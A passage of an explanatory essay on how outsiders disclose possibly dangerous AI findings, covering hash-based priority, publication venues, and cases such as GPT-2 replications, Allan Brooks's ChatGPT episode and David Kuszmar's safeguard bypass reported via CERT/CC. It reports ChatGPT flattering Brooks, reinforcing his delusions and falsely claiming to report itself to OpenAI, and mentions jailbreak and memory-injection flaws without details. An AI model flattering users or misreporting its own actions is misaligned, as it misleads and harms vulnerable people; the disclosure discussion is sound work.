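Researchers who fear losing credit for an unpublished finding can protect their claim to a date with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the same file gets the same code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the file. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 64 characters. Adding one full stop changes the result completely:

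| Text | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | `d7a8fbb307d7809469ca9abcb0082e4f8d5651e46d3cdb762d02d0bf37c9e592` |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | `ef537f25c895bfa782526529a9b63d97aa631564d5d789c2b765448c8635fb6c` |

The hobbyist with the cheap training trick could do it like this:

1. Write the method and results in one file, `finding.pdf`, and include a line of 40 random characters.
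2. Calculate the hash. The command is `sha256sum finding.pdf` on Linux, `shasum -a 256 finding.pdf` on a Mac, and `certutil -hashfile finding.pdf SHA256` on Windows.
3. Post the hash somewhere public where the author can't change the date, and email it to two friends.
4. Keep the exact file in two safe places, because opening it and saving it again may change the hash.

If the hobbyist publishes the file two years later, anyone can calculate its hash and compare it with the old post.

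The random characters matter most when the secret is short. Suppose the student with the recipe model hashed only the phrase that disables its safeguards. Someone with a list of ten million likely phrases could hash them all on a gaming graphics card in under a second and see which one matched. Adding forty random characters to the phrase makes such guessing hopeless. The hobbyist should also post the hash without mentioning a dangerous secret.

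A matching hash proves that the text existed by the date of the post. It doesn't prove that the text is correct or that the author had the idea first. It also doesn't show that this was the author's only prediction, because a person could post hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true.

### Matching the finding to its readers

A DOI makes a paper easy to cite and hard to lose, but it doesn't make people aware of it. Most visitors to SocArXiv arrive looking for a particular paper or author. On Zenodo, a new depositor's paper can have a DOI while the site is still keeping it out of search engines. Researchers have to find their own readers, and sending a link to five people who work on the same problem will probably bring in more of them than the DOI will.

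The programmer's best first step is a short LessWrong post, with the logs and code on Zenodo. The post can attract criticism within days, and the DOI keeps the data available to anyone who wants to check it. If the result holds on several models, a workshop paper is worth the extra months.

Once the phrase is safe to publish, a page on the student's personal site is enough, as long as the provider links to it from the model's page, where the people who need the warning will look.

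The engineer should cut the forty pages to their strongest argument and post it on LessWrong or the EA Forum, with links to the people whose views it contradicts. If the replies don't refute it, a journal that publishes philosophy or theory may consider the full version.

None of these venues suits the hobbyist's training trick while it still seems dangerous. The hobbyist can post a hash of the file and keep the file itself on an encrypted drive.

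## How has the field handled outsiders' claims so far?

In 2019 a student in Munich faced almost the same choice as the hobbyist with the training trick. He had tried to copy a language model that OpenAI considered too risky to publish, and he could have put his copy online at any time. His is probably the best-documented case of an outsider with a possibly dangerous AI system. Other outsiders whose cases are documented include a man who wrongly believed he had broken the world's encryption and a researcher who found a real flaw in ChatGPT.

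### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

OpenAI trained four versions of its language model GPT-2, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, it announced that it would release only a much smaller model, as an "experiment in responsible disclosure". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the uses that worried OpenAI: fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. Under its policy of "staged release", OpenAI published the larger versions one at a time and studied the risks in between.

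Outside opinion was divided. EFF, a digital rights group, objected more to how OpenAI withheld the model, hinting at dangers without backing them up, than to the withholding itself. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision. It questioned the common view that access to AI is always good and argued that how people use powerful AI is increasingly important.

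For a few months, the announcement increased interest in GPT-2 among the kind of people OpenAI wanted to keep it from. OpenAI monitored online forums and found users discussing how to misuse the model, which Solaiman and colleagues attributed to the press coverage. These users seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May.

### A student trains a copy

The student was Connor Leahy, who later coordinated Conjecture's infohazard policy. At the time, he was a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich and had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he says he had never worked with this type of model or with the Google processors he used to train it.

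Google provided most of the computing for free through a program for researchers. Whenever Leahy ran short, he told the program's staff, who usually gave him what he asked for. He trained for about a week on a machine he believed was more powerful than OpenAI's. He spent around 200 hours on the project and €600–800 on other cloud services.

In early June Leahy announced that he would publish the model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to." He had already published his code, samples of the model's writing and two smaller models, one of them slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released by then. In a long companion post, he asked readers to try to prove him wrong and promised to change course if anyone did.

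Researchers accepted Leahy's offer, and OpenAI helped him measure how good his copy was. On 13 June, about a week after the announcement, he wrote that he had decided not to release the copy.

The measurements were embarrassing. They used perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model gives each correct word wᵢ the probability p(wᵢ), its perplexity over N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p(wᵢ)). A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

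| Test | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, from Wikipedia | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA, last words of passages from novels | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank, from newspaper articles | 36.51 | 202.29 |

In *Addendum*, a short post about these results, Leahy judged that his copy was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. People had argued for a week about whether to release this weaker model.

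Leahy listed his mistakes frankly. He had let test text mix with the training text, and he had used measurements whose mathematics he didn't understand. He had published writing samples from a version only about halfway through training. His main mistake was assuming that similar code and equal hardware would produce an equally good model. He explained that he had become nervous once he realized what he might have, and had acted rashly. Independent researchers today could make all of these mistakes, and few would have OpenAI's help in finding them.

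Leahy kept the model private anyway, for two reasons. He thought he knew what had gone wrong and that it would be easy to fix, so someone might save computing by starting from his copy. This reason is rather weak, since his code was already public and the copy was so poor. He also thought a release would undermine the message of his decision, which was mostly about trust. A laboratory's caution achieves little if an outsider promptly reverses its choice, and he didn't want to set that example. He wrote that this second reason applied even if the model was no good.

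### Two students publish theirs

In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a full-sized copy of GPT-2. It scored about as well as the original on most tests, so it was a much better copy than Leahy's.

Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues gave two main reasons in *OpenGPT-2* for releasing their copy of GPT-2. The first was that OpenAI's policy relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but two students with no experience of language models had just copied it, so many others could too. The second was that models like GPT-2 were then the best tool for detecting text written by such models, so people trying to detect it needed a copy.

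The first reason is only partly convincing. Gokaslan and Cohen valued their computing power at about $50,000, and Google had donated it through the same program that helped Leahy. Many people could have followed their instructions, but far fewer had that much computing power. Publishing the finished model gave it to people who couldn't have trained it themselves.

Their point about detection is harder to answer. OpenAI shared the full model privately with four research institutions, but Solaiman and colleagues describe "extensive negotiation" over the agreements, and two master's students would probably have had trouble getting such an agreement.

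Gokaslan and Cohen also tried several times to ask the researchers who wrote the GPT-2 paper about details of the model and its tests, but never reached them. In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and complained that it was unclear whom to contact at other organizations about unpublished models. In November Solaiman and colleagues added that OpenAI had been "largely unable" to find out how replications were going. So OpenAI was looking for people who had copied its model while two of them were trying to reach it. The students' questions may have gone to busy researchers while other employees handled publication policy.

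MIT Technology Review found mixed reactions that August. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, a group that includes OpenAI, called staged release "a useful experiment" because it had made researchers discuss how to publish risky work. Others thought the copies had made the withholding pointless, and Cohen was still critical of OpenAI's decisions.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. A survey by Cornell researchers had also found that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). Other groups had released larger models since August, but OpenAI wanted to finish its plan so that others could learn from a complete example.

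Some of its findings, however, gave reason for concern. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also acknowledged that it could see what amateurs wrote on public forums much more easily than what governments did in private.

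Solaiman and colleagues conceded much of the students' case. They wrote that keeping the largest model secret was no longer workable, because OpenAI had described its method and released the smaller models, so a motivated group could rebuild it. They described both student projects without criticizing either, and they thanked Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

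Neither student decision changed much. Gokaslan and Cohen released a full-sized model less than three months before OpenAI did. Leahy's decision not to publish kept a weak copy off the internet for a few months at most. One team's release settled the matter for everyone else who could have published a copy, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The effect Leahy cared about, making others more careful later, is impossible to measure.

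The cost of training a model like GPT-2 has since fallen sharply. The programmer Simon Willison quotes figures that Andrej Karpathy published on 31 January 2026. OpenAI's original training run used 32 chips for 168 hours at about $8 per chip per hour, or roughly $43,000. Karpathy could now spend $73 and about three hours to train a model that scores slightly better on a set of 22 tests.

That is a roughly 600-fold drop in cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold per year. At the same rate, a training run that costs $43,000 today would cost around $1,000 in four years. So if someone keeps a method private because only rich groups could use it, that protection will probably not last long.

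Willison also quotes Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2 and looked back on the decision in 2024, when he was at Anthropic. Clark thought that well-informed forecasts of AI risks generally come true eventually, but that people are bad at predicting when, on what scale and with how much harm. He saw this as a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify action now. A hobbyist deciding whether to publish faces the same problem with much less evidence than OpenAI had.

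### Allan Brooks and the broken encryption

Allan Brooks, a recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, asked ChatGPT about pi on 6 May 2025. Over the next 19 days he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics called "chronoarithmics". He spent nearly 300 hours on the conversation, according to *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (Hill and Freedman, New York Times, 2025).

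The most alarming claim was that chronoarithmics could defeat the encryption protecting banks and governments. Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that ChatGPT urged Brooks to alert the authorities. On 15 May he wrote to officials at the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other institutions, attaching disclosure documents the chatbot had written. He also messaged cryptographers across North America on LinkedIn, where ChatGPT had suggested he call himself an "independent cryptography researcher".

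In the messages, Brooks claimed that his system had "successfully breached" encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The recipients would have been reasonable people to tell if this were true, but Brooks had no training in computer science and didn't understand the code behind the claim. Futurism adds that he once misspelled the theory as "chromoarithmics" and that ChatGPT adopted the misspelling without comment.

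One person, a cryptography expert, answered. Two days later, the expert sent Brooks some puzzles to crack with his theory, and then stopped replying. This was a good response to a stranger's claim because it took little effort and gave anyone who could really break modern encryption an easy way to prove it.

The agencies' silence was also understandable, but it meant that Brooks's only explanation for it came from ChatGPT. On 17 May the chatbot told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him, and he began looking through his curtains before going outside.

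Brooks then tried to check the claim with Google's chatbot, Gemini, but he asked a leading question. Gemini replied that if chronoarithmics worked, he would be a genius of almost unprecedented power. ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically with Gemini's answer.

Later Brooks wrote to astronomers about a radio message from space that ChatGPT had supposedly decoded. None replied. He could understand a famous scientist ignoring him, but he had also written to dozens of junior researchers about a message from aliens, and their silence bothered him.

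On 24 May Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini and described the matter neutrally, as a hypothetical. This time its answer put the chance that such a discovery was real at close to zero. For half an hour he relayed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT replied that the discoveries were false. eggsyntax's guide warns against taking criticism back to the original chatbot, and Brooks was probably lucky that it worked. The new conversation and the neutral wording seem to have helped most.

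Brooks's second claim, that ChatGPT itself was dangerous, was much better received. He complained to OpenAI and, after several automatic replies, a member of the support staff wrote that his experience showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". The press covered the case, and the OECD recorded it in its incident monitor as *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025).

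The evidence for the second claim was the conversation itself, which other people could examine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, ran OpenAI's safety tools on more than 200 of the messages. The tools classified 86% as agreeing unwaveringly with Brooks and 91% as flattering him as unique. Adler also noticed that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was reporting itself to OpenAI's staff, although it had no way of doing so, as OpenAI confirmed.

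Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. OpenAI hadn't filed a defense when Milton wrote in March 2026. It told Milton that the case was "incredibly heartbreaking" and promised to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress.

Milton describes another Ontario man, Joe Alary, whose case is closer to that of someone building an AI system at home. Alary spent five months and more than $25,000 on an AI assistant that he believed was also leading him to a grand theory of physics. He then hired programmers in the United States to build an interface for it. They opened his files and found only meaningless fragments of code, because he had been overwriting the previous day's work each time he saved. The programmers looked at his files because he was paying them, but someone who emails a surprising claim to a stranger can't normally count on having their work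 checked.

### David Kuszmar and the flaw in ChatGPT

In November 2024, David Kuszmar, a freelance AI security researcher, discovered a way around ChatGPT's safeguards by chance while studying how the model makes decisions. He then had great difficulty telling anyone who could fix it.

heise online's *ChatGPT* describes the route his report took. Kuszmar contacted OpenAI soon after the discovery, and the company referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that handles its bug bounty. He also tried several US authorities, including the FBI, which showed no interest. Next he went to the technology news site BleepingComputer, whose journalists tried with him to reach OpenAI, again without success. Finally he took the finding to CERT/CC, which got through to the company.

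CERT/CC's staff reproduced the flaw several times, according to their notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), which credits Kuszmar. They notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published the notice on 30 January 2025, exactly at CERT/CC's usual 45-day limit. By then OpenAI had mitigated the flaw, and a spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing it.

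heise online, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the method still worked after OpenAI's fix if the user added a few small tricks. Even so, an outsider with no institution behind him got a large company to act on a real fault within about three months of finding it.

His lack of an affiliation was only part of the problem. Tenable, a security company, also had trouble reporting a different flaw, according to the timeline in its *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. On 30 December 2024, OpenAI twice sent Tenable back to Bugcrowd and described the bounty program as the only way it could help, although Tenable had explained that it couldn't use the platform. Later that day, an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable had the right address, and Tenable sent its full report.

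Even Tenable, a professional security firm, had trouble with OpenAI's reporting system, but it got through much faster. It knew to insist on a proper security contact, and its reputation may have helped. OpenAI has since published more detailed reporting rules, as described earlier, so a researcher today might have an easier time than either of them.

### Two people who asked what to do

One person was alarmed by a paper on a new AI method, which they found in an online group of people who wanted to make AI more powerful. They thought some members would use it to gain power for themselves, so they asked on LessWrong whether to send a draft warning to people who ought to know. They were pointed to a half-built "watch team" and given other advice as well.

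The answers conflicted. One person advised them to talk to a trusted friend first, and to lean strongly toward doing nothing. Another recommended posting about it on LessWrong, because safety-minded readers would see it and few others would. A third suggested emailing Anthropic and then, if nobody there seemed to understand, working down a list of other friendly researchers.

Each answer suited a different kind of paper. Posting is harmless if the paper is minor or already well known, but it is a bad idea if the paper is powerful and few people have noticed it. One commenter asked whether the paper would get attention anyway. The person replied that a warning could still make it spread faster, which is Bostrom's attention hazard. Nobody who answered knew which paper it was, so they couldn't judge how serious that risk was.

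When the person later judged the paper minor, they implied this had happened to them before, but they still thought the approach was promising. Someone who has had several false alarms could use them to estimate how likely the next is to be real, though few people keep count.

Karl Krueger, another LessWrong user, thought he might know how to make existing AI systems interact with the world in a more humanlike way without redesigning them. He hesitated to post the idea in case it really would make AI more capable, but he also knew that many people wrongly believe they have made such discoveries. His best guess was that an expert would tell him somebody had already tried it and nothing interesting had happened.

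He listed his options without describing the idea and asked readers to choose. He could post the idea, tell a friend closer to AI research, write to MIRI in capital letters, do whatever the chatbot Claude advised, spend a week or more working out how to test it, or forget about it.

The fullest reply ranked testing the idea first, but only if Krueger had the time and felt generous, because testing a speculative idea is a lot of work. Telling a friend who could keep a secret was also reasonable, though no one knows everything that researchers have tried, and explaining a new idea is usually harder than it looks. Doing nothing was a fully acceptable default.

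Krueger told a friend about the idea and then dropped it. He avoided both likely mistakes, spreading a dangerous method and spending months on a worthless one, but without a test nobody can tell whether the idea would have worked. That seems an acceptable loss for an untested idea that its own author doubts. The same approach would be a poor way to treat a measured result, like the student's finding that one phrase disables a model's safeguards.

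### What got a useful answer

These outsiders differed in whether they already knew the recipient, whether others could reproduce their result, whether they wrote to a particular person or office, and how much they asked for.

| Who | Knew the recipient already? | Could others run it? | Whom they asked | What they asked for | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leahy | Not as far as is known | Partly: code and smaller models | Everyone, in a public post | Reasons not to publish | Arguments, and OpenAI's help with testing |
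| Gokaslan and Cohen | Apparently not | Yes, once they published | The authors of the GPT-2 paper | Technical details | Nothing |
| Brooks, on encryption | No | No | Government agencies and many experts | Urgent action on a worldwide threat | One set of puzzles |
| Kuszmar | Apparently not | Yes | OpenAI, US authorities, then CERT/CC | A fix for one flaw | A partial fix and public credit |
| The person alarmed by a paper | Unclear | No | A forum | Advice | Conflicting advice |
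| Krueger | Yes, his friend | No | A forum and one friend | Advice | Advice, after which he dropped the idea |

A claim has the best support when others can test it. CERT/CC could reproduce Kuszmar's flaw, so its staff didn't have to decide whether to trust him. OpenAI tested Leahy's copy and settled within days how strong it was, which argument alone could not have done. Brooks had pages of explanation but nothing an official could usefully try, and even the one correspondent who helped him had to invent a test.

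Modest requests also seem to help. Leahy asked for a reason to change his mind, which any reader could give in a paragraph. Brooks needed officials to take a stranger's word that the world's encryption had failed, and to act on it. But the claims also differed in how believable they were, so the wording of the request may have mattered less than it appears.

A report sent to a named recipient can still fail. Gokaslan and Cohen had a serious project, wrote to people who could answer and asked only for technical details, but were unsuccessful. Kuszmar's early messages also failed, although they went to organizations with good reason to care. CERT/CC was different because handling such reports is its job.

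Already knowing someone probably helps, as it does with arXiv endorsements, but these cases provide very little evidence of it. Only Krueger clearly knew the person he told, and a friend's opinion about an untested idea is a weak test of whether contacts help. Leahy and Kuszmar both got results without any known connection to OpenAI.

The table leaves out deadlines, which may have mattered as much as anything in it. Leahy had announced a date for making his model public, and OpenAI was helping him within a week. Kuszmar's report came under CERT/CC's 45-day limit. Gokaslan and Cohen don't mention setting a deadline when they wrote to OpenAI. Two cases are too few to be sure that deadlines help. A deadline from a stranger can easily sound like a threat, and Leahy's worked partly because he had also promised to listen.

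### The cases nobody hears about

All of these cases are public because somebody published a model, talked to a journalist, went to court or asked a question on an open forum. People who sent one email, heard nothing and gave up have left no record, and neither have people who found a real fault that the provider quietly fixed. The known cases are therefore a biased sample and can't show how often outsiders get a reply.

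The distortion could be very large. Suppose 1,000 outsiders report something and 20 get a useful answer. If half of those 20 cases become public, along with 1% of the other 980, the public record will contain about 10 successes and 10 failures. A reader would conclude that half of all reports get a useful answer, when the true figure is 2%. With different numbers, the record could also make the field look less responsive than it is, because faults that companies fix in private rarely make the news.

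Many cases may be missing from this record. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, some of which never became widely known. By January 2026, Brooks was helping to run a support group of more than 200 people affected by chatbot delusions, including relatives. Milton describes several members whose stories closely resemble his, but no magazine has covered most of the members' cases, and nobody has counted how many members wrote to a government agency or a laboratory first.

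People who keep quiet for good reasons are the hardest to count. One commenter on Krueger's question imagined that perhaps 30 people in the 1980s had each noticed the same dangerous trick with nuclear or biological weapons and dropped it. If so, probably none of them learned about the others.
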